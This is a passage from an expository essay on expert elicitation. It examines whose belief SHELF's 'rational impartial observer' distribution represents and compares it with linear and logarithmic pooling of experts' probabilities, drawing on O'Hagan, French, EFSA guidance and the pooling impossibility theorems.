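# The rational impartial observer in expert elicitation: whose belief a consensus distribution represents

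## Combining several experts' probabilities into one distribution

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for expressing what experts know about an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution. Governments, regulators and engineers use it when a calculation needs a number and there is little data on it, or only data on something slightly different. A facilitator, who knows the procedure but is not one of the experts, asks the questions and challenges the answers. With a single expert, the distribution represents what that person believes. Usually, though, there are several experts who disagree, and the client still wants one distribution. One widely used procedure, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), asks the experts to agree on what a fictional "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing their discussion. The reason for introducing this observer depends on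 what a probability is taken to mean.

### Probability as somebody's belief

Some statisticians use the word "probability" only for things that repeat, such as coin tosses and measurement errors. But many policy questions are about things that happen once, such as how many people over 85 will have diabetes in 2035. On the subjective view, which Frank Ramsey set out in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed, a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something. Simon French's *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2025) quotes a summary by Dennis Lindley: if you don't know the value of a quantity, you should describe your uncertainty about it with probabilities. One of Lindley's examples is a defendant's guilt. The defendant either did it or didn't, so the probability can only describe the belief of whoever is judging the case. Two jurors can hold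 different probabilities and both obey the rules, which require only that each juror's own probabilities be consistent (if guilt gets 0.7, innocence gets 0.3).

A quantity that could take many values needs a whole distribution, but people don't have one ready to state, so facilitators ask for a few points on it, called quantiles. The median is the value that the person thinks the quantity is equally likely to be above or below. The lower quartile splits the range below the median into two equally likely parts, and the upper quartile does the same for the range above it. Suppose a health statistician is asked by what percentage an illness will grow in ten years and gives a median of 20 and quartiles of 16 and 25. Software then fits a smooth curve to these points. A lognormal curve, which has a long right-hand tail, passes through all three and puts the chance of growth above 30% at about 11%.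 A symmetrical normal curve misses the quartiles by roughly half a point and puts that chance at about 7%. The statistician gave neither figure, so until somebody looks at the curve and accepts it, part of the distribution is only a by-product of the software.

Asking experts about the tails directly may not reveal what they believe. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Tony O'Hagan (2019) describes an experiment in which people on a training course imagined driving a customer to Heathrow airport. Some first gave a journey time that they were 95% confident of not exceeding, while others first gave a time that they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan acknowledges that this is one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% bound interpret this as "very likely", and that the 95% in their answer may not express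 any belief of theirs.

Beliefs also change with evidence. A person's prior is their probability before taking some piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is their probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives the step from one to the other: multiply the prior for each possibility by the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. Say an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a pump is faulty. An alarm goes off, of a kind that sounds for 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones. The engineer's posterior is

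(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

A colleague who started at 50% and trusts the alarm equally ends at 80%. Neither has made a mistake; their conclusions differ because their priors did. Bayes' theorem does not supply a prior free of opinion, so a posterior, like a prior, is a particular person's belief.

### Several experts, one distribution

In July 2014 O'Hagan ran an elicitation workshop for a project the UK Department of Health had commissioned on the demand for health services in 2035. One target was the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over. O'Hagan's team broke this down into the rate of such conditions in 2012, the percentage change in that rate by 2035, and the number of people aged 85 and over in 2035. The team had good data for the 2012 rate and projections for the population, but needed judgement for the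 percentage change. Five people provided it: a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, a National Health Service officer for the allied health professions, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist.

Consulting all five experts makes sense because an epidemiologist and a policy analyst, for example, know different things about old age. SHELF's developers, O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, recommend a group because it can bring together the range of knowledge and opinion in an expert community. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, add that a well-chosen group gives more reliable judgements that are easier to defend.

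Analysts want a single distribution for a more mechanical reason. To carry uncertainty through a forecast like this one, they often use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from that input's distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. Each simulation takes one distribution per input. An analyst could run a separate simulation for each of the five experts and hand over five forecasts, but then somebody in the department would have to combine them, and that person presumably knows less about long-term illness than the experts do.

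Aggregation means turning several experts' judgements into one distribution, and there are two kinds. In mathematical aggregation, or pooling, a formula combines distributions that the experts have stated separately. For example, if three forecasters put the chance of rain at 20%, 30% and 70%, an equally weighted average gives 40%. In behavioural aggregation, the experts discuss the question and agree on a single distribution themselves. The third forecaster might mention a radar image that the other two had missed, and the three might then agree on 60%.

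According to O'Hagan, pooling lets experts work separately, so no strong personality can dominate and no junior has to contradict a professor. But it also means the other two forecasters never hear about the radar image. Discussion lets the forecasters share that evidence, but it also lets senior or forceful experts sway the others, and it risks groupthink, in which seeking agreement makes a group overconfident. Some procedures combine features of both. In the probabilistic Delphi method, experts exchange anonymous estimates and reasons over two or three rounds, and a formula then combines any estimates that still differ.

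Combining the experts' probabilities does not by itself settle what the resulting distribution represents. The same distribution would mean different things to a decision maker who wants advice, a committee about to vote and a panel writing for the public.

### French's three settings

French drew the relevant distinction at a 1983 conference in Valencia, and the field still uses it. *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* (French, Hanea and colleagues, 2021) restates it in terms of who is responsible and accountable for the consequences.

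In the "expert problem", a group of experts advises a decision maker outside the group. For example, the owner of an old dam might consult engineers before deciding whether to strengthen it. Only the owner is accountable for the decision, and the owner's belief is the one that counts in the end. The owner starts with a view, revises it after hearing the engineers, and may reasonably discount an engineer with a record of overconfidence. Bayesian reconciliation formalizes this by treating the experts' statements as data and using them to update a named decision maker's prior. A different owner could reasonably reach a different posterior after hearing the same engineers.

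In the "group decision problem", the experts are also the people who decide. Chang (1985), in *The Group Consensus Problem*, gives the example of a group that forecasts demand for a commodity and must then decide how much to produce. The members are jointly accountable. They may combine their judgements formally to look fair and rational, but French and colleagues expect each member to vote according to their own view after hearing everyone else's. It would also be harder here to justify giving less weight to a colleague with poor judgement, since that colleague has as much right to a vote as anyone.

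It is doubtful that such a group has a belief of its own, beyond those of its members. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for merging individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. In the lecture slides *Expert Judgement*, French concludes from this and related results that group decisions do not exist and that analysts should concentrate on the process. Even so, for practical purposes, the beliefs that drive the production plan belong to the people around the table, who will have to live with the plan.

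The third setting is the "textbook problem", in which a group of experts reports its judgement for other people to use later, in circumstances not yet defined. Chang's example is a panel of meteorologists who must issue a single forecast but have no decision of their own that depends on it. French and colleagues cite the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. French's slides add asteroid impact, and describe the experts as broadcasting their views to decision makers they do not know. The meteorologists' forecast may reach a farmer, an airline and a couple planning an outdoor wedding. These users took no part in the panel's discussion and supplied no prior, and the meteorologists themselves disagreed.

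The dam's owner has a posterior, and so does each member of the committee behind the production plan, but there is no obvious person whose belief the published forecast represents. This last case is also the least studied. French (2012), in *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis*, remarked that much had been written about the first two settings and little about this one. French and colleagues repeated the remark nine years later and suspected that the lack of structure puts people off.

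When a group has no single decision maker, an obvious option is to imagine one. Chang discusses a proposal in which an imaginary "supra decision maker" listens to the group and updates accordingly. Chang objects that the updated opinion is the supra decision maker's own probability. The members have no particular reason to share it, and for them it is just one more opinion to take into account. This objection is hard to answer on the subjective view of probability. Alternatively, each member could play the supra decision maker in turn and report an updated opinion. The group reaches a consensus if these reports converge, but the original problem remains if they still differ after several rounds.

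Chang's own solution is to treat the published distribution as something the group chooses, with each member valuing it by how well it does once the truth is known. If all members value it in the same way, and that way gives each of them a strict incentive to be honest, then the distributions that cannot be improved for one member without making another worse off are exactly the weighted averages of the members' own distributions. This result leaves the weights open. It identifies reports that all the members could accept, but does not establish that any of them believes the report.

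Another option is not to combine the judgements. In a set of slides, French advises experts who write for unknown users to publish their individual judgements, with background on each expert and data on how well each one judges, so that later analysts can build their own priors. This seems clearly right for an analyst with time and training, but the couple planning the wedding will still want one number.

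French and colleagues point out that actual studies often mix the settings. The 2035 workshop resembled the expert problem because it had a known client, but that client was a government department, which does not have a prior in the way that the owner of a dam does. Many people use such a distribution, including some whom nobody could have named in 2014.

### "Whose probability distribution is this?"

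O'Hagan proposes asking whose belief the result of any aggregation method represents. Elicitation is meant to represent uncertainty, and on the subjective view uncertainty always belongs to a person. A pooled distribution is nobody's belief. If the three forecasters hold 20%, 30% and 70%, for example, none of them holds the average of 40%. In behavioural aggregation the experts do agree on a result, but O'Hagan doubts that a group has any beliefs to represent when its members have merely compromised, each accepting a figure for the group without believing it. Wilson and colleagues similarly conclude that none of the four most widely used procedures yields a distribution that belongs to a real individual, and that only the Sheffield method has tried to specify whose belief the distribution represents, by attributing it to a rational impartial observer.

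Roger Cooke, who devised the best-known system for weighting experts by their past performance, bases the legitimacy of the result on the procedure. On Cooke's account, as French and colleagues describe it, the parties can reach a "rational consensus" if they commit themselves beforehand to a method that is open to review, tested against data and fair to the experts. Someone who accepts this can use the result without asking who believes it. Attributing the distribution to a fictional person is also less odd than it sounds, because even committed subjectivists do not always tie a prior to one real person in practice. French says that the prior in a scientific analysis may match no actual scientist's knowledge and may mix several real and imaginary points of view. For French, the analysis shows what an idealised "model scientist" would conclude, and real scientists learn from the comparison.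 French (2024), in *Whose Judgement?*, also argues that the right person to ask may differ between statistical, risk and decision analysis.

A reader can also adopt a distribution that represents nobody's belief, which makes it the reader's own. Wilson and colleagues allow this, but they want a clear reason for choosing one method's output over another's. That seems fair, since averaging the forecasters' probabilities gave 40% and their discussion gave 60%.

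For anyone who treats probability as personal belief, a pooled distribution that represents nobody's beliefs causes trouble when the analysis needs a judgement that the experts were never asked for, such as whether two quantities are independent. Two quantities are independent for a person if learning one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. O'Hagan's example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next total lunar eclipse visible from home. An analyst with several uncertain inputs has to know whether to treat them as independent. The analyst can ask a single expert directly, and SHELF's experts can say what the rational impartial observer would think. With a pooled distribution there is nobody to ask, so, as O'Hagan points out, the facilitator or the client imposes the answer.

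## What the experts are asked, and whose belief the answer represents

In SHELF, the facilitator asks about the rational impartial observer only after each expert has read the evidence, written down a private judgement, seen the other experts' judgements and argued about the differences. The observer is someone who has watched all this, so what the observer could believe depends on how those steps went.

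### Private judgements and discussion

The client's staff first gather the relevant evidence into a dossier. The experts read a draft, send in any missing evidence, and keep the final version in front of them during the workshop. As O'Hagan explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, people tend to rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily, which is often recent or their own, and the dossier reminds them of the rest.

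O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts who will listen to each other. An eminent person with fixed opinions may be more useful as the author of a written submission for the others to consider at the workshop. Before starting, the experts practise on a different quantity and agree on an exact definition of the one they will estimate. Otherwise they might argue about a number when they disagree about what counts as, say, a long-term illness.

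Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. To test these limits, the facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside. If they would believe the report rather than suspect a mistake in it, their limits are too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes experts think about the whole range before they settle on a favourite value, which helps reduce overconfidence. They then add a median and quartiles, which divide the range into four intervals, and check that they would be equally willing to bet on each.

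Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, adapt SHELF to a common problem in medicine. A clinical trial often ends while many patients are still alive, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, needs to know how many will live much longer. The private judgements of three invented experts, about the percentage of patients still alive at some later date, might look like this:

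| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible value | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Lower quartile | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest plausible value | 0% | 8% | 7% |

The facilitator now shows everybody all the answers, usually with a curve fitted to each expert's. The written record identifies experts only by letters, so their answers are anonymous to readers. The medians here are close together, and Oakley and colleagues advise against spending time on small differences between medians, because an expert who says 10% might struggle to explain why it isn't 13%. They look instead for cases where one expert gives at least a 25% chance to values that another considers implausible. B and C disagree in this way, since B would be very surprised if more than 15% of the patients survived, while C gives a 25% chance that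 more than 20% will. Perhaps C knows of some patients who lived far longer than expected, or B is assuming something about the treatment that C rejects.

The experts then give their reasons, referring to the dossier where they can. The facilitator encourages the quieter ones to speak, stops people repeating themselves and tries to gauge the strength of the competing arguments. O'Hagan warns facilitators that an argument is not twice as good because two people make it. Some experts change their minds at this stage, but O'Hagan expects the experts to still hold different beliefs when they leave the workshop.

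### The instruction

So the facilitator changes the question. In O'Hagan's version, the experts judge what a rational impartial observer might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgements and listening to their discussion. Oakley and colleagues add that the observer has studied the dossier, has understood the whole discussion and favours no expert over another, but may have noticed that some arguments had better evidence. They stress that this is a different question from asking what any of the experts thinks.

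Facilitators also tell the experts that the observer would not completely agree with any one of them and would see merit in all their opinions. The reasoning is probably that the observer has heard several well-informed people disagree and has to allow that any of them may be right. An observer who adopted B's distribution unchanged would be treating C's disagreement as no evidence at all. This reasoning usually holds, but if A and B discovered during the discussion that they had misread the trial data, a rational observer might well agree completely with C. The advice therefore works better as a rule of thumb than as part of the observer's definition.

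An impartial observer can see merit in every opinion and still find some arguments much more persuasive than others, so somebody has to judge how persuasive each one is. O'Hagan gives this job to the experts because they understand the arguments best. An epidemiologist can tell whether a survey supports a policy analyst's conclusion, but the client usually can't. The drawback is that the experts are then judging their own arguments. Asking them about an outsider's belief is supposed to help them judge fairly, since one expert can admit that another made a good case without having to give in to them.

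Oakley and colleagues point out that if the experts have reached no consensus about the quantity itself, the observer has more reason to be unsure of it. The observer's distribution will therefore often be wider than most of the experts' own.

### How the wording has changed

The idea was in print by June 2014, when the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, published *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment*. Its "Sheffield method" follows version 2.0 of SHELF, and O'Hagan and Oakley both belonged to the working group that prepared the guidance. In this method, the facilitator asks about "an intelligent and impartial observer" who has taken in the experts' opinions and arguments. In a worked example a few pages later, the observer is called an "impartial expert". It is unclear whether SHELF's own documents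 mentioned such a figure by then.

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline applied SHELF to more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. Its statisticians Dallow, Best and Montague (2017) write of a "Rational Independent Observer" in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, while O'Hagan's 2019 article uses "rational impartial observer". Both terms have the initials RIO. In June 2019, O'Hagan listed the new features of SHELF's fourth version in *Welcome to SHELF v4*. The observer was not among them and was presumably already part of the method, but O'Hagan still counted it among SHELF's "specific new concepts" in his 2023 lecture series, *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*. EFSA has also kept the Sheffield method, and Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues (2024) report on two recent courses in it in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation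 (EKE)*.

These wordings describe slightly different people. At GlaxoSmithKline the experts often belong to the team developing the drug, and their distribution goes to a board that decides whether to pay for the next trial, so it makes sense to imagine someone independent of the project. But someone with no ties to the project can still be unfair, for example by always trusting statisticians over doctors, and a team member can be fair. "Rational" is also stricter than "intelligent" if it means obeying the rules of probability, which many intelligent people don't. The "impartial expert" differs from the rest because an expert would bring their own knowledge to the discussion and might correct everyone in the room, whereas an observer has mainly what the others provide.

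### Three probabilities instead of a median

In the private round, facilitators try not to suggest any values, because people's answers move towards numbers they have just heard. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people at training courses, who had to judge how many Muslims the 2011 census counted in England and Wales. Half gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. The other half answered the same questions in reverse order. On average, those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities for both.

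By the time of the group judgement, the experts have already heard dozens of values, so hearing a few more should do little harm. The facilitator picks three values and asks what probability the observer would give to the quantity being above or below each one. In the survival example, these might be 10%, 15% and 20%. O'Hagan suggests choosing the lowest value so that the experts will probably give a 0.2 to 0.3 chance that the quantity is below it, and the highest so that they will probably give the same chance that the quantity is above it. The middle value should lead to an answer of around 0.4 or 0.6, because 0.5 is too easy to say without thinking.

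According to O'Hagan, if the facilitator asked for the observer's median, the experts would look at their own medians and negotiate a figure between them, when they should be asking which value the observer would consider equally likely to be too high or too low. Asking for probabilities instead makes them think afresh, because they have no earlier answers to the same question to negotiate over. Oakley and colleagues add that the change of method helps experts remember that they are no longer giving their own opinions.

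EFSA's guide predates this advice and has the group agree on a median and quartiles. In its worked example, four invented experts judge how many bacteria a gram of food will contain after a journey. Their private medians are 100, 200, 350 and 500, and the group settles on 275, the midpoint of the middle two. Their lower quartiles are 20, 100, 100 and 125, and the group settles on 100, again the midpoint of the middle two. For the upper quartile the group chooses 950, although the same rule would give 1,000. Three of the experts revise their views during the discussion, so the match could be an accident, and the numbers are made up. But the result looks very much like the bargaining O'Hagan describes.

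The rest of EFSA's example also makes it unclear whose numbers these are. The experts think the first fitted curve understates the risk of heavy contamination, so they raise the observer's median from 275 to 330. They seem to have chosen 330 for its effect on the upper end of the curve. The new curve, which they accept, has a median of about 310, a value nobody proposed. If the observer has a median at all, it is presumably 310 rather than 330.

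The facilitator also has to challenge the group's answers "on behalf of RIO", as O'Hagan puts it, mostly by comparing them with the experts' earlier private judgements and the discussion that followed. If the group is much more certain than the spread of private judgements suggests, and nothing in the discussion explains why, the facilitator should suspect groupthink. EFSA suggests that the facilitator calculate an equally weighted average of the experts' original distributions as a yardstick, but keep it hidden so that the group doesn't copy it.

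Oakley and colleagues add a check on the final curve. At each end of the curve, the facilitator finds the values beyond which 1% and 10% of the probability lies. The experts should confirm that the observer would more or less rule out anything beyond the 1% values, but not everything beyond the 10% values. If the observer would be astonished by any result beyond a 10% value, the curve is too wide.

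This gives a good deal of authority to the facilitator, who may know nothing about bacteria or cancer. The facilitator can tell whether an answer fits the discussion, but usually can't tell whether the discussion was right.

### The 2035 workshop

O'Hagan ran the 2035 workshop to help the government plan its health workforce. Five experts judged the percentage change in the rate of long-term conditions among people aged 85 and over, assuming "business as now". They spent the morning on training, practice and going through the evidence, then turned to this quantity in the afternoon. Their private judgements varied widely, but they finished discussing them fairly quickly.

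The group then agreed that the observer would give a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4%. O'Hagan concedes that this seems small. Only one of the five experts, Expert F, had privately given such a rise a probability below 0.25. The average of the five was therefore at least 0.2, and it was exactly 0.2 only if Expert F gave zero and the other four each gave exactly 0.25. So the observer's probability of a large rise was almost certainly lower than the average of the experts' private probabilities.

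This may be reasonable, because F may have had a good argument that moved the observer towards F. O'Hagan, the facilitator, reports that the experts had to defend the figure and had reasons for keeping it. But nobody wrote down the challenge or the reasons, and O'Hagan accepts that a reader will rightly wonder whether the final judgements are fully defensible. The omission matters more here than it would for an average. Anybody can recompute an average from the private judgements, but a reader needs to know what F said to tell whether a rational observer would have moved towards F.

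The software then had to match three probabilities using curves with only two adjustable parameters, so no fit could be perfect. The experts rejected the first candidate, a Student-t curve, because it is symmetrical and their judgements were lopsided. They accepted a lognormal curve that starts at −2%. The facilitator pointed out that this curve gives zero probability to a fall of more than 2%, but the experts thought the observer could ignore that possibility.

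Strictly speaking, a rational observer could not give a 3% fall zero probability. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero, and an observer with this curve could never come to believe in a 3% fall, even after counting the patients. The experts presumably meant that such a fall was too unlikely to affect the forecast, which seems reasonable when the client's main worry is having too few nurses. But the published curve then only approximates what the observer believes.

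The experts also had to say what the observer would think about other age groups. They produced separate distributions for people aged 40 to 65 and for those under 18, and the project could then estimate the ages in between by drawing a smooth curve through the three groups. The experts decided that the observer would treat all three changes as independent. O'Hagan says they considered the groups far enough apart for this. That judgement is debatable, since a change in how doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, would probably affect both the middle-aged and the old. But the experts made it as a judgement about the observer's beliefs, so another expert can dispute it on those terms.

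The case is better treated as an illustration than as a historical record, because O'Hagan changed some details for publication to make certain ideas clearer.

### What the answer could mean

When the 2035 group agreed on 0.2, they agreed on what a hypothetical person, the rational impartial observer, would believe. There are at least four ways to interpret such a statement, and most of them have some support in what SHELF's developers and users have written.

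Oakley and colleagues ask for the probability judgements that the observer "would make", which taken literally means that the experts are predicting what a bystander would think. That bystander would have to be a fairly definite person, but the description "rational impartial observer" does not determine what the person would conclude. Being rational would mean having consistent probabilities and updating them by Bayes' theorem, being impartial would mean favouring none of the experts, and being an observer would mean having the dossier and the discussion as evidence. Updating also needs a prior, which the description does not supply.

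Imagine that two such people sat through the 2035 workshop. Beforehand, one gave a 10% chance to a rise of more than 4%, and the other gave it 40%. Both decide that what they read and heard is 2.25 times as likely if such a rise is coming as if it isn't. The first ends up at

(0.1 × 2.25) / (0.1 × 2.25 + 0.9) = 0.2,

which is the group's figure. By the same calculation, the second ends up at 0.6. Neither has been irrational or taken sides, and nothing in the instruction tells the experts which of these people to imagine.

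An impartial observer who starts with no opinion is hard to define. In EFSA's food example, the experts agreed that a gram of food would almost certainly contain between 5 and 5,000 bacteria. An observer who spreads belief evenly over that range starts with an 80% probability that the gram contains more than 1,000. Another observer might spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, with equal probabilities for 5 to 50, 50 to 500 and 500 to 5,000, and would start with a 23% probability of more than 1,000. Both could claim to have no opinion. An observer with no background knowledge would also struggle to understand the discussion, let alone judge which arguments were better.

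The dossier could help if it contained figures for similar cases. Dallow and colleagues find it useful to tell experts how often drugs at the same stage of development have succeeded, and an observer could start from that success rate. However, somebody would still have to choose which drugs count as similar, and SHELF's instruction does not tell the experts to reason this way. The group's answer, taken as a prediction, therefore has no definite fact to match. If an organiser seated ten disinterested people in the room and asked them afterwards, they would probably give ten different distributions, and all ten could be rational.

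O'Hagan's phrase "might reasonably believe" sounds more like advice. On this reading, the experts jointly recommend a distribution to anyone who was not there and has no better information. EFSA comes close to this view when it has the facilitator explain that the experts are better placed than EFSA to judge what an impartial observer could reasonably believe. The words "rational", "impartial" and "observer" then describe a standard for the recommendation. It should follow from the evidence and arguments, give no argument extra weight because of who made it, and suit an outsider who has heard everything but has no stake in the result.

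The prior, in this case, is whatever background the experts think a sensible outsider should bring. They may agree on that easily enough for chronic illness, where past rates are a natural place to start. SHELF leaves it to them, though, and has no step in which they write it down. Advice has the further advantage that it need not be uniquely correct. A doctor can recommend one of two equally good treatments without claiming that the other would be a mistake. (Whether rationality really allows more than one answer is disputed, and the dispute becomes serious when experts hold incompatible models.)

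A client might hope to get the distribution they would have reached themselves after spending the day in the room. O'Hagan encourages this hope by saying that the observer's distribution is, in effect, what people want when they consult several experts. The "observer" would then be a member of the audience who wasn't in the room, and "rational" would mean that this person updates properly, which most audiences don't. "Impartial" is harder to satisfy. An investment board at a drug company has money at stake and has probably watched many promising drugs fail. Its members have their own priors, and to represent them the experts would have to find out what those priors are, which is not a step in SHELF. The observer can represent a reader who has no relevant opinion or is happy to adopt someone else's. That probably includes most people who read a published forecast, but it excludes many of those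 who commission one.

The remaining possibility is to treat the observer as a character in a model. This idea comes from the paper that French prepared for the Royal Statistical Society's conference of September 2026. The paper is about how scientists learn from data, so applying the idea to SHELF is an extension. French distinguishes descriptive models, which represent how people and things behave, from normative models, which represent an idealised world where people always reason consistently. A Bayesian analysis uses a normative model to work out what an idealised statistician would infer from the data. Following the statistician Glenn Shafer, French regards the use of such an analysis as argument by analogy. Roughly, the model scientist starts from a prior, sees data and reaches a conclusion, and a real scientist in a similar enough situation has a reason to conclude something similar.

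Some of what O'Hagan writes fits this well. He calls the observer an abstraction and says the distribution belongs to the observer "at least notionally". The observer can be as rational as the theory requires, since no real person has to be that rational, and the modeller can make the observer impartial by deciding that only the content of an argument affects its weight. Observing just means receiving the model's inputs. The prior is no longer mysterious either, because it is a choice the analyst writes down and can vary to see how much the result depends on it.

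SHELF's experts do not build such a model. They state the observer's final probabilities directly, without giving a prior or showing how the observer got from it to those probabilities. Someone who dislikes the 2035 distribution therefore can't ask for it to be rerun with a different prior, as they could with a Bayesian analysis. They have only the summary of the discussion, which doesn't give the reasons for the figure of 0.2. French also warns that some uncertainty always remains outside a model, because matching the model to the world takes judgements that nobody can quantify. In SHELF's case, this would include the chance that the dossier and all five experts share the same mistake, which an observer who relies on them is unlikely to notice.

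Advice seems to fit the instruction best of the four. It does not depend on facts about an imaginary person or require the experts to know their readers, and it makes sense of the word "might". It still leaves the prior unstated, so two equally careful groups could hear the same arguments and recommend different distributions because they had different outsiders in mind.

### Agreeing about the observer while disagreeing about the quantity

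Suppose that after discussion B still thinks it hardly possible that more than 20% of patients would survive, while C still gives it a 25% chance. The facilitator asks what probability the observer would give to survival above 20%, and both accept 10%. B accepts because an observer who had heard C's case could not dismiss it, and C accepts because the observer would also have noticed that A and B both considered such a high figure implausible. B is not being inconsistent, since the 10% is the observer's probability and not B's own. Dallow and colleagues therefore say that experts should not have to accept the consensus as their own belief.

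It is less clear why B should keep the same estimate. If C's argument is good enough to bring a rational outsider to 10%, it ought to have some effect on B as well. Perhaps twenty years of treating such patients have given B a feel for how they decline that is hard to pass on, and the observer has only B's word for it. In that case B's confidence and the observer's caution are both reasonable. But B may also just trust their own judgement more than an impartial person would, in which case B should revise the estimate.

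When the final curve differs markedly from an expert's original one, EFSA suggests a question the facilitator can ask: has the expert changed their mind, or do they only recognise that an impartial observer would give weight to the other experts' views? Both answers are acceptable and lead to the same curve, so a reader cannot tell from the curve how many of the experts believe it.

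## The observer's distribution compared with an average of the experts

In the survival example, the three experts' private probabilities that more than 20% of the patients would survive average about 8%, close to the 10% that B and C accepted on the observer's behalf. In other cases the two figures can differ a lot, and we can't tell when from the experts' probabilities alone. If they were always this close, there would be little point in using the observer, because averaging is easier.

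### Several kinds of average

Most people who talk about averaging experts have the linear pool in mind. If expert 1 gives an event A the probability P₁(A), expert 2 gives it P₂(A) and so on, the pool gives it

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. They can all be equal, or the analyst can base them on how well each expert has done before.

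The logarithmic pool uses a geometric average, so it multiplies the experts' probabilities where the linear pool adds them:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ.

Here x must be a single, fully described possibility, and the constant c rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If any expert gives x zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, so people who use this pool usually assume that no expert does. For two equally weighted experts and a yes-or-no question, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the experts' odds.

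The two pools often agree closely. For the three rain forecasts of 20%, 30% and 70%, the linear pool gives 40% and the logarithmic pool 39%. The choice matters much more with small probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, the linear pool gives about 5% and the logarithmic pool about 1%.

Some analysts average the experts' quantiles instead, which gives yet another distribution. In an example from Hartley (2020), *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, one expert spreads belief evenly from 0 to 5 and another from 5 to 15. The linear pool has lower and upper quartiles of 2.5 and 10. Averaging the two experts' quartiles gives 4.375 and 8.125, a range half as wide. The midpoints in EFSA's food example look like this kind of average.

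### Two conditions that no formula can meet together

Theorists choose between formulas by listing properties that a good one should have and working out which formulas have them. Two properties matter most here.

The alarm raised one engineer's probability of a faulty pump from 10% to 31% and a colleague's from 50% to 80%. The linear pool of the two new figures is 55%, but if an analyst had first averaged the priors to get 30% and then updated on the alarm, the result would have been 63%. The logarithmic pool gives 57% in either order. This property, called external Bayesianity, means that the experts can update before pooling or the analyst can update the pool afterwards with the same result, provided everyone agrees how strongly the evidence supports each possibility. Dietrich and List point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that without this property, someone can influence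 the result by choosing when to release information, as whoever hears the alarm first could do here by choosing between 55% and 63%.

The logarithmic pool has a different weakness, which is that its probability for an event can change when the analyst divides the event into finer cases. Suppose two experts each give a 50% chance that the pump is faulty, but one gives 40% to a motor fault and 10% to a worn seal, while the other gives the reverse. If the analyst asks only whether the pump is faulty, both pools give 50%. If the analyst asks about the two faults separately, the logarithmic pool gives each 22%, for a total of 44%, while the linear pool gives each 25%, for a total of 50%. The linear pool has the marginalisation property, which means that ignoring a distinction after pooling gives the same result as ignoring it before. Equivalently, the pool's probability for an event depends only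 on the experts' probabilities for that event.

Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that marginalisation leads almost inevitably to the linear pool. Dietrich and List set out the assumptions: there are at least three possibilities, the formula must accept any distributions the experts might state, and it must give zero probability to any event that all the experts give zero. Requiring the formula to repeat a unanimous opinion would work equally well in place of the condition on zeros. The weights must also be the same for every event, so an analyst can't give the epidemiologist more weight on disease and the policy analyst more weight on policy. Without the condition on zeros or unanimity, the formula can also mix in a fixed distribution that no expert influences. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) shows this for continuous quantities.

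External Bayesianity leads to the logarithmic pool, but under more technical assumptions. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest showed that the logarithmic pool is the only possible formula under certain regularity conditions. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) summarises the result as needing only external Bayesianity and respect for unanimity. That summary is a little too simple, because Dietrich and List note that those two conditions also allow formulas whose weights change with the experts' opinions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) describe the whole family in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. One way to exclude all but the logarithmic pool is to require that, apart from the final rescaling, the pool's figure for each possibility depend only on the experts' figures for that possibility.

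A formula can have both properties only if it copies one expert and ignores the rest. Christian Genest proved this in 1984, and Koliander and colleagues prove a version for continuous quantities that assumes no expert rules out any value. French likewise reported in 1985 that no fixed formula could meet two reasonable consistency conditions, a result O'Hagan mentions in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* as a difficulty for pooling. The conflict arises only with three or more possibilities. A single yes-or-no question has no distinctions to ignore, so the logarithmic pool has both properties.

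Choosing a formula just by counting its good properties would be a mistake, because the formula that copies one expert's distribution has ten of the twelve properties that Koliander and colleagues examine.

### Two experts who both say 0.8

In practice, a simpler problem seems more serious than the impossibility results that get most of the attention in the theoretical literature. Suppose two engineers judge whether an old dam has begun to leak internally. Both start from even odds and separately arrive at a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Each has therefore seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 4. Both pools return 0.8, whatever the weights.

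If the two engineers read the same log of water pressure, 0.8 is right, because they share one piece of evidence and it should multiply the odds by 4 only once.

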